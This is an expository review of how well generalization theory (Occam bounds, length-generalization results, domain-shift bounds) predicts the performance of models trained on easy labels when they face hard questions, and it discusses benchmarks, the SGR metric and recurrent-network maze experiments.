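# How well generalization theory predicts easy-to-hard results in language models

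## What easy-to-hard generalization is and how it is measured

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard examples after being trained with correct answers to easy examples only. Researchers study it mostly in language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. They measure it on questions with known answers, drawn from school and university science, competition mathematics and chess puzzles. It matters in practice because, if training on correct solutions to high-school problems also makes a model better at research problems, people could train models on work they can check and then use them on questions whose answers nobody knows.

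Generalization theory is the part of machine-learning theory that studies how a model will perform on examples not in its training data. It should predict when a model trained on easy problems will also do well on hard ones. It is much less clear whether it does so for current language models, because much of the theory concerns far smaller networks that learn one task from scratch.

### The labeling problem

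Before a model can learn from a question, someone has to write down the correct answer, called the label. This is cheap for easy questions, but difficult reasoning tasks are expensive and slow to annotate, according to *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which proposes a way to train models from a small set of solved easy problems. Labels for hard questions can also be wrong, even when experts write them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people who hold a PhD or are studying for one can make errors on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics problems, even though the problems have objective answers.

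Benchmarks, the fixed question sets that researchers use to test models, have the same problem when experts write them at the edge of their own knowledge. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) describes an audit that found errors in 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of specialist academic knowledge. Expert reviewers also found errors in 30 of a separate set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark that runs from undergraduate to research-level problems. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones across all tiers.

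Such errors distort measurement as well as training. After the auditors removed the faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the average physics score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. Researchers who used the uncorrected questions to test how well a training method generalizes to hard physics would have mistaken errors in the answer key for poor generalization.

Labels for easy problems are cleaner than labels for hard ones, but they still contain errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports invalid questions in a set of grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and in a high-school mathematics test that an earlier revision of both sets had missed. Still, a competent adult can find and fix a mistake in a grade-school problem. At the other extreme are open research problems, which people can write down but have no answer key for. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*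 (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics as an example.

### Ways of training on easy answers

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. For example, training raises the probability that the model assigns to "degrees" after "water boils at a hundred". Nobody labels anything at this stage, and the text covers both easy and hard subjects.

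Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task, such as 160 high-school science questions with their answers. In-context learning puts worked examples into the prompt without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, a user might show the model ten solved high-school questions and then ask it a college question.

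A linear probe also leaves the model alone. It is a simple linear classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. For a question with four answer options, Hase and colleagues feed the model the question together with each option in turn. They take the vector of activations *z* at the last token, compute the score *w·z*, and pick the option that scores highest. Only the weights *w* of the probe come from the labeled examples. (Hase and colleagues use "finetuning" for all three methods, which is looser than common usage.)

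Any of these methods can run on easy-only supervision, which provides correct answers for easy examples and none for hard ones. Weak-to-strong training has a similar aim, but the model receives unreliable labels for the tasks people care about, including hard ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model represents a human supervising tasks that are too hard for them to judge reliably.

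The danger in that setup is that the larger model learns the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues showed, using linear probes on a set of science questions, that the severity of this problem depends on the kind of mistake. A student trained on labels from a weaker probe, which it could reproduce exactly, did little better than those labels. When the researchers instead made equally many errors by flipping correct labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. Human errors on hard problems are unlikely to be random, so Anthropic's Alignment Science team suggests that easy-only supervision may be especially useful where labels on hard tasks would be systematically wrong. The drawback is that the training examples no longer resemble the tasks the model has to perform. The team lists the tradeoff between good labels on unrepresentative tasks and poor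 labels on representative ones as an open problem.

### Comparing three models

A high score on hard questions after easy-only supervision shows little by itself, because the model might have answered those questions just as well before. Nor does a low score show that the easy examples were at fault, since the questions might be beyond the model whatever it trains on. Hase and colleagues deal with both possibilities by comparing three versions of the same pretrained model on hard test questions:

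- the zero-shot baseline, which receives no labeled examples;
- the easy-trained model, which receives correct answers to easy questions;
- the hard-trained model, which receives correct answers to hard questions.

The comparison is fair only if the last two see the same number of examples. That limits the size of the experiments, because hard questions used for training can't also be used for testing. Hase and colleagues had 603 questions in the college-level part of their science and mathematics set, so they trained probes and fine-tuned models on 160 examples and kept the rest for testing.

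Researchers can train the hard-trained model only if they have reliable hard labels. Every such experiment therefore simulates a lack of hard labels by withholding them from one model, then uses them to grade the results. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to unsolved scientific questions, where almost no amount of human effort would produce a reliable label.

To summarize the comparison they define the Supervision Gap Recovered, or SGR:

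SGR = (easy-trained − zero-shot) / (hard-trained − zero-shot)

Each term is an accuracy on hard test questions. Suppose the zero-shot model gets 40% of them right, the hard-trained model 60% and the easy-trained model 55%. Hard supervision adds 20 points and easy supervision adds 15, so the SGR is 15/20, or 75%. An SGR of 100% means that easy labels were as useful as hard ones, and zero means that easy labels added nothing. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100%, which made the subject interesting to AI alignment researchers.

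Burns and colleagues use a similar ratio for weak-to-strong training, the performance gap recovered, but they measure the gain from the weak supervisor's accuracy instead of the zero-shot baseline. On chess puzzles, some of their large models trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. If such a model still beats its supervisor, their ratio is positive even though training made the model worse. The SGR would be negative in that case, provided that training on hard data helped.

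The SGR is unreliable when its denominator, the accuracy gain from hard training, is small. If hard training raises accuracy only from 40% to 42%, an easy-trained model at 41% has an SGR of 50%, one at 43% has an SGR of 150%, and one at 39% has an SGR of −50%. With 600 test questions, the standard error on a single accuracy near 40% is about 2 points, so models with the same underlying ability could produce all three values. Testing every model on the same questions reduces the noise in the differences but doesn't remove it. The SGR is also misleading when hard training lowers accuracy. If easy and hard training both lower accuracy from 40% to 38%, the SGR is 100%.

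This problem also occurs in practice. Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, with in-context learning and reported the following values on hard test questions.

| Test questions | Easy and hard defined by | SGR, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (grade-school science) | School grade | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school or college | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
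| StrategyQA (general-knowledge trivia) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 |

The first figure is informative. The middle one looks almost identical to it apart from the interval. The last is compatible both with easy supervision having no effect and with it working better than hard supervision.

A very low baseline distorts the SGR in a different way. Llama-2-70b solved under 5% of the word problems in GSM8K with no examples and 56% with eight worked solutions in the prompt (both figures are for problems of all difficulties). Part of that gain presumably comes from seeing how to set out a solution, which an easy example can show about as well as a hard one. The SGR counts this part as recovered supervision too.

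Sun and colleagues report plain accuracies rather than a ratio like this. In their experiments on competition mathematics, models with human supervision on easy problems alone sometimes did better than models trained on problems of every level, so full supervision was not an upper limit on performance. Reporting accuracies, or at least including them alongside the ratio, seems safer because the SGR can be 100% even when easy and hard training both leave the model at 44% accuracy.

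### Who decides what is hard

Measuring easy-to-hard generalization requires dividing questions into easy and hard. One way is to use how hard people find each question. Hase and colleagues use school grade, expert ratings, the kind of thinking a question demands (from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument), question and answer length, and the number of reasoning steps in a human-written solution. The cutoffs are partly a matter of judgment. For grade-school science, they count grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard. For GSM8K, they count problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six or more as hard. Sun and colleagues use the five levels that come with their mathematics problems, counting levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard.

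Chess puzzles have a finer scale of human difficulty. The website Lichess counts each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the player and the puzzle, so puzzles get Elo ratings just as players do. Burns and colleagues treat puzzles rated above 2000 as hard and try several cutoffs for the easy set, from 800 to 1300. This lets them vary the difficulty gap between training and test examples, which is fixed in advance when a dataset is only split into easy and hard.

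The alternative is to measure a question's difficulty by how well models answer it. Burns and colleagues do this for their language tasks, defining difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently gets the question right after training on correct answers. Hase and colleagues average the probability that several smaller models assign to the right answer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimate difficulty from the recorded answers of thousands of models. Where no human ratings existed, Burns and colleagues used a hybrid method, in which GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier and they built ratings from many such comparisons.

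The right measure of difficulty depends on the purpose. Human difficulty is the scale that matters for the practical problem because it determines which labels people can supply. Model difficulty is closer to what a theory of learning describes, which is what is hard for the learner. An experiment that uses one scale may therefore not test a claim about the other. For example, a result that holds when difficulty is measured by school grade may not hold when it is measured by how often models get a question wrong.

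### What counts as a prediction

In an experiment, a wrong prediction about hard questions does little harm because researchers can check it against an answer key, but in the intended use there is no key. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI systems that would carry out safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of that research consists of tasks with no clear criteria of success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers could train the systems on related tasks that are easier to supervise, but they would then have to predict how the training generalizes, because nobody can score the hard task directly. The only other option Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues see is to get better at evaluating the hard task itself.

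To predict a result, a theory has to rule out some outcomes before the result is known. A theory that can only explain the result afterward would be of little use to someone in this position.

Many theorems about generalization are upper bounds on error. Roughly, they state that a model's error on new examples is at most its error on the training examples plus a penalty, which can depend on how flexible the model is or how much the new examples differ from the training examples. Suppose a model gets 10% of easy training questions wrong and the penalty is 95 percentage points. The theorem then guarantees an error of at most 105% on hard questions. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because error can never exceed 100% anyway. A bound of 80% is hardly better when each question has four options, because random guessing is wrong 75% of the time. A bound of 30% would be a real prediction, but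 a model could still do far better without contradicting it. Surprisingly good results on hard questions therefore cannot refute a theory that offers only upper bounds.

A conditional claim such as "the model will generalize if pretraining has given it the relevant skill" is a testable prediction only if someone can measure the skill beforehand, by some means other than the hard questions. If success on those questions is the only evidence for the skill, the claim fits any result, because a failure can be explained by saying the model lacked the skill.

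The prediction must come first, but a theory that predates language models can still meet this requirement. It can have implications for an experiment that nobody had imagined when it was proposed, and it is fair to judge the theory by them. But no part of the prediction may depend on the outcome. For example, researchers can't choose a difficulty scale, or a measure of how far apart two sets of questions are, after seeing which choice fits.

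Predictions also differ in how many outcomes they rule out. The prediction "Accuracy on a fixed set of hard questions falls as the training questions get easier" passes the test, because it would be wrong if accuracy stayed flat. But it is compatible with an SGR of 95% and with one of 5%, and someone deciding whether to rely on a model's unchecked work needs to know which to expect.

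## What simplicity, extrapolation and shift theories predict

Most of the theories that bear on easy-only supervision began as answers to other questions: why simple rules tend to hold up on new data, when a network can handle longer inputs than any in its training set, and how much accuracy a classifier loses when the data change. Each line of work implies something about a model trained on answers to easy questions only, but applying it requires translating its terms, because the original papers are about things like strings of symbols and product reviews rather than exam questions.

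### Simplicity

Many rules fit any set of labeled examples. Suppose that in 160 multiple-choice science questions for ten-year-olds, the right answer always shares more words with the question than the wrong answers do. A learner could get all 160 right by knowing the science or by counting shared words. Simplicity theories hold that learners favor the simplest rule that fits, which here is presumably counting shared words.

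Part of this is a theorem about how far people can trust a simple rule, and part is an empirical claim about which rules networks actually learn. The theorem, usually called the Occam bound, goes back to *Occam's razor* (1987), a paper by Blumer and colleagues. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives a version that becomes the following when the length of a rule measures its simplicity:

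test error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here b is the length of the rule in bits, n is the number of labeled examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the examples are unrepresentative enough to make the bound fail. The language for writing rules must be fixed before anyone sees the labels.

The proof starts with a single rule, fixed in advance. Each training example is then like a coin toss that comes up "wrong" with a fixed probability, so the chance that the rule's error on the n examples is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²). But a learner picks its rule after seeing the examples, and among a huge number of bad rules a few will fit by luck. The proof therefore divides the accepted risk δ among all the rules, giving a rule of b bits a share of δ/2^b. (These shares add up to at most δ if no rule's description is the beginning of another's.) Setting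 e^(−2nt²) equal to δ/2^b and solving for t gives the square root in the formula. Langford works with two-way classification, but the proof uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so the bound also covers questions with four options.

Suppose a rule of 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 characters of plain text, gets all 160 training questions right. With δ = 0.05, the added term is √((693.1 + 3.0)/320), or about 1.47. The bound then guarantees only that the test error is at most 147%, which rules nothing out. The rule would have to fit into about 457 bits to bring the guarantee below 100%, and into about 255 bits to bring it below 75%, the error rate of random guessing. A guarantee of 25% would require either a rule of 24 bits, or three characters, or about 5,600 labels for the 1,000-bit rule. A linear probe with a few thousand weights is longer than 1,000 bits even if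 each weight takes up a single bit.

It makes sense that the bound is empty here, because the answers to 160 four-option questions amount to only 320 bits. A 1,000-bit rule could store the whole answer key and contain nothing that would help with new questions. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter on the theorem, makes the general point that a rule loses predictive power as its length approaches that of the data. Langford did obtain informative bounds of this kind for simple classifiers on small standard datasets, but noted that most bounds computed from training data are too loose to use.

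Even a tight Occam bound wouldn't help with easy-to-hard generalization, because it covers only test items drawn from the same distribution as the training items. Every result depends on the assumption that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, which Langford calls the only assumption in the theoretical model that nobody can verify. If a language model trained on easy questions had a guaranteed error of at most 5% on new easy questions, the theorem would not limit its error on hard ones.

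The theorem also doesn't show that simple rules are more likely to be true. The proof works for any division of the risk δ among the rules that doesn't depend on the labels. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes fun of the usual interpretation by asking why we shouldn't prefer the theory whose statement uses the letter "e" least often. A learner that favored such rules from the start would get an equally valid bound. A strong guarantee depends on the learner having a prior, which is a preference among rules that it holds before it sees any labeled examples, and on some rule it strongly prefers fitting the data. The prior could come from pretraining instead of simplicity.

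A simplicity theory needs its empirical claim to predict anything about hard questions. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) state one for transformers, the network design behind current language models, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* They propose that on tasks with symbols and exact answers, a transformer tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training set, with length measured in a programming language suited to transformers. On this account, if that program is also correct on harder inputs, the network will be too. They call this a toy model and don't claim that the weights of a trained network resemble the program.

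This predicts that easy-only supervision will fail wherever a shortcut suffices on the easy examples. For example, carries rarely travel far in sums of two random long numbers, so a program that looks only two places to the right of each digit gets nearly every sum right. It fails on 44,445 + 55,555, where the carry from the last digit runs through the entire number. A training set of random sums contains few such cases, so it gives a learner that prefers short programs little pressure to find the full procedure. To make long carry chains common in training, Zhou and colleagues chose the length of the chain first and then a sum that has it. Their networks could then add longer numbers than those they had trained on.

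Transfer should therefore also be better from hard to easy than from easy to hard, because hard examples rule out shortcuts that easy ones allow. A rule that works on the hard sums also works on the easy ones, but the reverse is often false. This prediction depends on the shortcuts failing on the hard examples. Hard exam questions can have their own shortcuts (perhaps the longest option is usually right), and if many of their labels are wrong, the simplest rule that fits them may be worse than a shortcut.

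Predictions based on simplicity also depend on how simplicity is measured. Zhou and colleagues compare two measures on a task where a transformer must report whether 20 bits are all 1. In the training data, the last five bits are always 1. Abbe and colleagues had earlier proposed that transformers learn the function of lowest polynomial degree that fits the training data. That function ignores the last five bits, because bits that never change don't improve the fit. But in the programming language Zhou and colleagues use, the shortest program is a single line that searches the whole input for a 0, and skipping five positions would take extra code. The two measures therefore lead to opposite predictions for inputs with a 0 among the last five bits. The trained transformer got all such inputs right, as program length predicts.

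The claim that learners favor simple rules predicts nothing until someone chooses a measure of simplicity. For science questions, nobody has a measure that would show how much longer the rule "know the physics" is than "count shared words". Even for symbolic tasks, Zhou and colleagues think that finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable, so they can't say in advance how varied the data must be. The theory can predict whether easy or hard training data will work better more reliably than it can predict any particular accuracy.

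### Extrapolation

Length generalization means performing correctly on inputs that are longer, or need more steps, than any seen in training. It has the most developed theory of any form of easy-to-hard generalization, because researchers can easily measure an input's length and specify the correct procedure exactly.

The theory builds on RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021. Its instructions correspond to operations that a transformer layer can perform, such as collecting information from earlier positions in the text or changing the value at each position. Zhou and colleagues found RASP too permissive, since it includes programs that a transformer could run but would struggle to learn. Their restricted version, RASP-L, allows only small whole numbers. Its programs can compare two positions or move one step forward or back, but they can't calculate,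 say, the midpoint of the input. Neither language has loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat an operation more often when the input gets longer.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must exist for the task, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out shortcuts, meaning shorter programs that fit the data but fail on other inputs.

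Counting from one number to another meets the conditions. To continue the sequence 2, 3, 4 toward 5, a program finds the start of the problem, reads the two endpoints and the latest number, and adds one unless it has reached the end. None of these steps depends on the length of the sequence. Copying a list in which every symbol is different also has a short program, which finds the current symbol in the original list and outputs the one after it. If symbols repeat, that lookup is ambiguous, and the program would have to track exact positions, which RASP-L doesn't allow. The conjecture therefore predicts success at copying lists without repeated symbols, but gives no reason to expect it when symbols repeat.

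Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, is a standard hard case. The natural procedure reads through the string and flips a running answer each time it reaches a one. Because this is a loop, a transformer can't carry it out in a single pass on strings of arbitrary length. But if the model writes down the running answer as it goes, each step requires only reading the previous answer and perhaps flipping it, and a short program exists. The prediction for parity therefore depends on whether the model writes out these intermediate answers, and Zhou and colleagues got good length generalization when it did. The same reasoning might apply to word problems that models solve in writing, where a six-step problem could require the same kind of step as a two-step problem, repeated more times.

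The conjecture states conditions for success but none for failure. Zhou and colleagues also use it to predict failure on tasks for which they found no short program, but one may still exist. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. It argues that a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations chaotically until a useful one stands out, and nothing ensures that this will be the short program.

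In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replace the conjecture with a theorem, though for an idealized learner. They use a programming language called C-RASP. At each position, a C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add or subtract such counts, and test whether one count is at least as large as another. For example, it can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the counts. Programs can also use positions in limited ways, such as looking a fixed distance back. Because C-RASP is exactly defined, Huang and colleagues can prove that some tasks, including parity, cannot be expressed in it.

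For each length n, their idealized learner considers transformers that can take inputs of up to n symbols. It keeps those that are correct on every input of length n/2 or less, then picks one with the lowest, or nearly the lowest, complexity penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers, the size and precision of the weights, and the amount of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n, twice the training length.

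The proof works by elimination. Some correct solution has a penalty that doesn't change with length, so the learner never has to accept a solution with a much higher penalty. Only finitely many distinct algorithms have a penalty that low. Each incorrect one makes its first mistake at some length, and long enough training inputs rule it out, so eventually only correct algorithms remain. The theorem is in effect a simplicity argument that measures difficulty by length, with longer training examples ruling out shortcuts the way hard examples do.

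Huang and colleagues show that tasks outside the class require too much information to pass from one part of the input to another. When an input of 2N symbols is split in half, any solution their theorem covers can fit all the information that the second half of the computation uses from the first into a fixed multiple of log N bits. For N = 1,000, that is a fixed multiple of about 10 bits, whereas copying an arbitrary string of 1,000 zeros and ones requires 1,000 bits. Copying arbitrary strings is therefore outside the class for long enough inputs, as is adding numbers of any length. The guarantee doesn't cover these tasks, but this doesn't prove that a network will fail at them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem doesn't rule out success when the test inputs are at most twice as long as the training inputs.

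A transformer may be able to do a task at any given length and still not generalize to longer inputs. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle compute all the tasks Zhou and colleagues studied, although length generalization varies widely among them. Whether a task is in C-RASP predicts length generalization better than whether a transformer can compute it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) again found high accuracy on longer strings for languages within C-RASP and declining accuracy for languages outside it.

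The theorem is much further from practice than these results suggest. The idealized learner sees the correct output for every short input, rather than a sample of 160, and always finds a solution with nearly the lowest penalty. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the guarantee as one about a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that converge on the same algorithm. The guarantee doesn't specify the length at which this happens. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), it cannot in general, because no computable formula gives the training length that every C-RASP task of a given size would need.

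Zetzsche and colleagues consider C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalization they know of, but they discuss an apparent counterexample, parity restricted to strings with at most k ones. A C-RASP program for this task exists for every k. With k = 50, for instance, it can compare the count of ones with each of the 26 even numbers from 0 to 50. The theory therefore predicts success, yet networks fail at k = 50. They attribute the failure to the program's length, which grows with k. The number of training strings that guarantees success grows exponentially with that length. Checking only whether a string has more than k ones takes a much shorter program, whose length grows with the number of digits in k, so a number of training strings polynomial in k is enough. Both numbers are upper bounds and don't prove that parity needs exponentially many examples, but they suggest that the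 existence of a program is a poor predictor unless the program is also short.

Both theories therefore predict success only when one short program handles all lengths. This is relevant to easy-to-hard generalization when difficulty means the number of steps. For the word problems in GSM8K, the theories would predict good transfer if the longer problems only repeat the kinds of steps found in the shorter ones. Even this application is an analogy, since nobody has written a RASP-L program that reads word problems.

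Neither theory makes predictions about difficulty measured in school grades. A college chemistry question can be as short as a fifth-grade one and take a single step, but it is harder because that step requires a fact that no fifth-grade question mentions. No program for the fifth-grade questions, however general, would contain that fact. Training on high-school questions and testing on college questions therefore doesn't test either theory, whatever the result.

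### Distribution shift

Theories of distribution shift, a difference between the examples a model trains on and those people test it on, don't need to know what makes the hard questions hard. They ask only how different the two sets are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had in mind cases like a spam filter that learns from one group of people's email and then has to work for somebody new. With easy questions as the training data and hard questions as the test data, their bound is:

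hard error ≤ easy error + ½ divergence + joint error

The easy error is the learned rule's own error on easy questions. The divergence depends on all the rules the learner could have ended up with. Take any two of them and compare how often they disagree on easy questions with how often they disagree on hard ones. Half the divergence is the largest difference that any pair produces. The joint error belongs to the best single rule for both sets, the one with the lowest sum of easy error and hard error, and it is equal to that sum. (When researchers estimate the divergence from a sample of questions, the bound has a further term for sampling error.)

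The bound has a short proof. On a hard question, the learned rule can be wrong only if the best single rule is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on hard questions exceeds their rate on easy questions by at most half the divergence. On easy questions, they disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding the error rates and half the divergence gives the three terms.

Suppose the learned rule gets 5% of easy questions wrong. Suppose also that the two rules whose disagreement rate changes most between easy and hard questions disagree on 10% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, so half the divergence is 0.60. If the best single rule gets 2% of easy questions and 3% of hard ones wrong, its errors add another 0.05. The learned rule's error on hard questions is then at most 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.70, only slightly better than the 0.75 expected from random guessing among four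 options.

A hard error of just 10% would not refute this upper bound, because the bound has to hold for the worst rule consistent with the three numbers, and the model may have learned a much better one. An experiment can still test the looser idea people take from the bound, that transfer weakens as the difficulty gap widens and the divergence grows. That idea would be wrong if accuracy on hard questions stayed the same as the training questions became less like them.

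Ben-David and colleagues tested something similar with Amazon reviews. They trained linear classifiers on word counts to tell positive reviews of one type of product from negative ones, then applied them to clothing reviews. Product types further from clothing, by an approximate measure of divergence, produced higher errors. The bound did not estimate those errors well, since for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half. Ben-David and colleagues claim only that the bound has a similar shape to the true errors. This supports the looser idea, but for a far simpler learner than a language model.

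Estimating the divergence requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets of examples apart, and the better it does, the larger the estimated divergence. Someone with a set of unsolved research problems could do this before trusting a model with them. Estimating the joint error, however, would require answers to the hard questions. Ben-David and colleagues say that anyone with enough labeled target data to estimate it wouldn't have needed to adapt a classifier from other data. They treated it as negligible for the reviews, which is reasonable because "excellent" is praise in reviews of both books and kitchen appliances. It is harder to know whether one learnable rule covers both high-school physics and unsolved physics.

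The divergence can also be too high to give a useful bound for large networks. College questions use different words from fifth-grade questions, so a simple classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly, even if the vocabulary is irrelevant to finding the answer. And if a network is flexible enough, some pair of rules it could learn will agree on every easy question and disagree on every hard one. Half the divergence is then 1, its maximum, and the bound is uninformative however well the network would actually do. To get a useful bound, a theorist would have to consider only the rules that training might plausibly produce.

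Exchanging the easy and hard questions leaves the last two terms the same, because it changes neither the largest difference in disagreement nor the best single rule. If a learner fits its training questions equally well either way, the bound on its error on hard questions after training on easy ones is therefore the same as the bound on its error on easy questions after training on hard ones. Two different errors can have the same upper bound, so this doesn't contradict the claim that hard examples teach more. But the shift theory gives no reason to expect that they do, and a large difference between the two directions would have to come from something the bound leaves out.

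Ben-David and colleagues also calculate when training on examples of other kinds stops helping. With values close to those of the review experiments, the threshold is about 3,130 labeled examples of the target kind. Above that, the bound is lowest for a learner that ignores all other data, however plentiful, while below it, adding enough other data lowers the bound. The threshold depends on the complexity of the classifier and on the divergence, so the figure doesn't carry over to language models. If the pattern does, someone with a few reliable hard labels and many thousands of easy ones should train on both.

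### The predictions side by side

Under all of these theories, a learner that starts from scratch should not become competent on college-level questions from a few dozen easy labels. None of the papers puts it this way, but the inference is fairly safe. Fifty answers to four-option questions carry at most 100 bits of information, and the simplest rule that fits them need not cover college physics. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* restates the classical limit on how many examples a learner needs. That limit grows with the complexity of the class of possible rules, and any class that includes a rule for answering college questions must be very complex. The extrapolation theories predict success only on longer versions of the same task, and the shift bound guarantees nothing for a learner this flexible, so these two give no grounds to expect success but don't prove failure. A pretrained model that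 does well on college questions is not a counterexample, because the text it trained on already covered college subjects.

| | Simplicity | Extrapolation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only supervision should work if | the simplest rule that fits the easy examples is also right on the hard ones | one short program handles all lengths | the divergence is small and a single rule does well on both sets |
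| As the difficulty gap widens | accuracy holds until the shortcuts stop working, then drops | accuracy mostly holds if such a program exists and drops if not | transfer weakens |
| Easy-to-hard compared with hard-to-easy | hard-to-easy is better, because hard examples rule out shortcuts | no clear prediction, though longer training examples help | no difference if the learner fits both training sets equally well |
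| Difficulty measured in school grades | applies if shortcuts fail at higher grades | silent | applies |
| A few dozen easy labels, learner starting from scratch | no competence on college-level questions | no competence on college-level questions | no competence on college-level questions |

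## Tests on small networks trained from scratch

Researchers have tested these theories mostly on networks that start with random weights and learn a single task. Such a network has no earlier training data in which the test problems could have appeared. The tasks are puzzles or operations on strings of symbols, and the harder problems are usually just larger.

### Recurrent networks that run for longer

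In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on easy versions of three tasks and tested them on harder ones. In the simplest task, prefix sums, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0), so 1011 becomes 1101. The networks trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and were tested on strings of 40 or 44 bits. For mazes, they trained on 50,000 9×9 grids and had to mark the exact path through 13×13 grids. For chess, they trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles, all with Lichess ratings below 1,385, and had to find the best move in higher-rated ones.

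The experiment compared feed-forward and recurrent networks. A feed-forward network passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. The recurrent networks in this experiment applied the same block of four layers repeatedly. Both types had a fixed depth during training, but the researchers could run the recurrent block more times afterward. This is useful if the network has learned a step that it can repeat on a longer string or a larger maze.

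Without extra iterations, the recurrent networks did only slightly better than the feed-forward networks, solving 25% to 35% of the 40-bit strings, depending on depth, compared with 22% to 25%. With extra iterations, the recurrent networks' accuracy on longer strings rose above 90%. Feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers solved at most 53% of the 40-bit strings and 27% of the 44-bit strings. On the larger mazes, recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half, and with five more iterations they solved more than 70%. The gains in chess were modest.

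The feed-forward networks could solve the larger problems. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained them directly on longer strings and larger mazes, they did as well as the recurrent networks, with over 99% accuracy on strings and over 97% on mazes. The feed-forward networks trained on small examples therefore failed because of what they had learned from those examples. These figures also give a rough SGR for mazes. An untrained network would almost never draw an exact path, so the zero-shot baseline is about zero, and the SGR of the best recurrent networks is at least 70%.

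Early recurrent networks got worse if they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. In their tests, the older design reached 86% on 13×13 mazes after about 40 iterations and then declined. One reason is that the network received the maze only at the start. Each later iteration worked on the output of the one before, so errors could build up until information about the original maze was lost. Another reason is that training always ran for the same number of iterations, so the network could learn behavior that worked only at a particular iteration.

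Bansal and colleagues made one change for each problem. Their "recall" architecture feeds the original problem back in at every iteration. If φ is the network's current internal state, x the problem and r the repeated block, each step now computes r(φ, x) instead of r(φ). With their "progressive loss", training first runs the network for a random number of iterations that don't count toward the weight updates. It then runs the network for another random number and adjusts the weights so that this second stretch leads to the solution. Because the network isn't given the number of earlier iterations, it has to learn a step that improves any partial solution.

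The table gives the best accuracy that each version reached after training on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Next 100,000 chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Recurrent, neither change | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Progressive loss only | 11% | 0% | 82% |
| Recall only | 96% | 83% | 82% |
| Both changes | 97% | 97% | 83% |

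The networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. They no longer got worse when they ran for too long. Bansal and colleagues also let a network work on one maze for 50 iterations and then replaced its internal state with one from a different maze. Networks with recall recovered and solved the right maze at least 97% of the time, while those without it never did. The networks with recall seem to have learned a general procedure for solving mazes.

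In the same paper, Bansal and colleagues report a less encouraging side experiment, which they describe as preliminary. They trained networks with a different loss, which penalized long running times. These networks solved more than 99% of their training mazes and 93.8% of 33×33 mazes, but no 59×59 mazes. Anyone who had tested them only up to 33×33 would have had good reason to trust them on larger mazes, and would have been wrong. This is a problem for any plan to check a model on moderately hard questions and then rely on it for harder ones.

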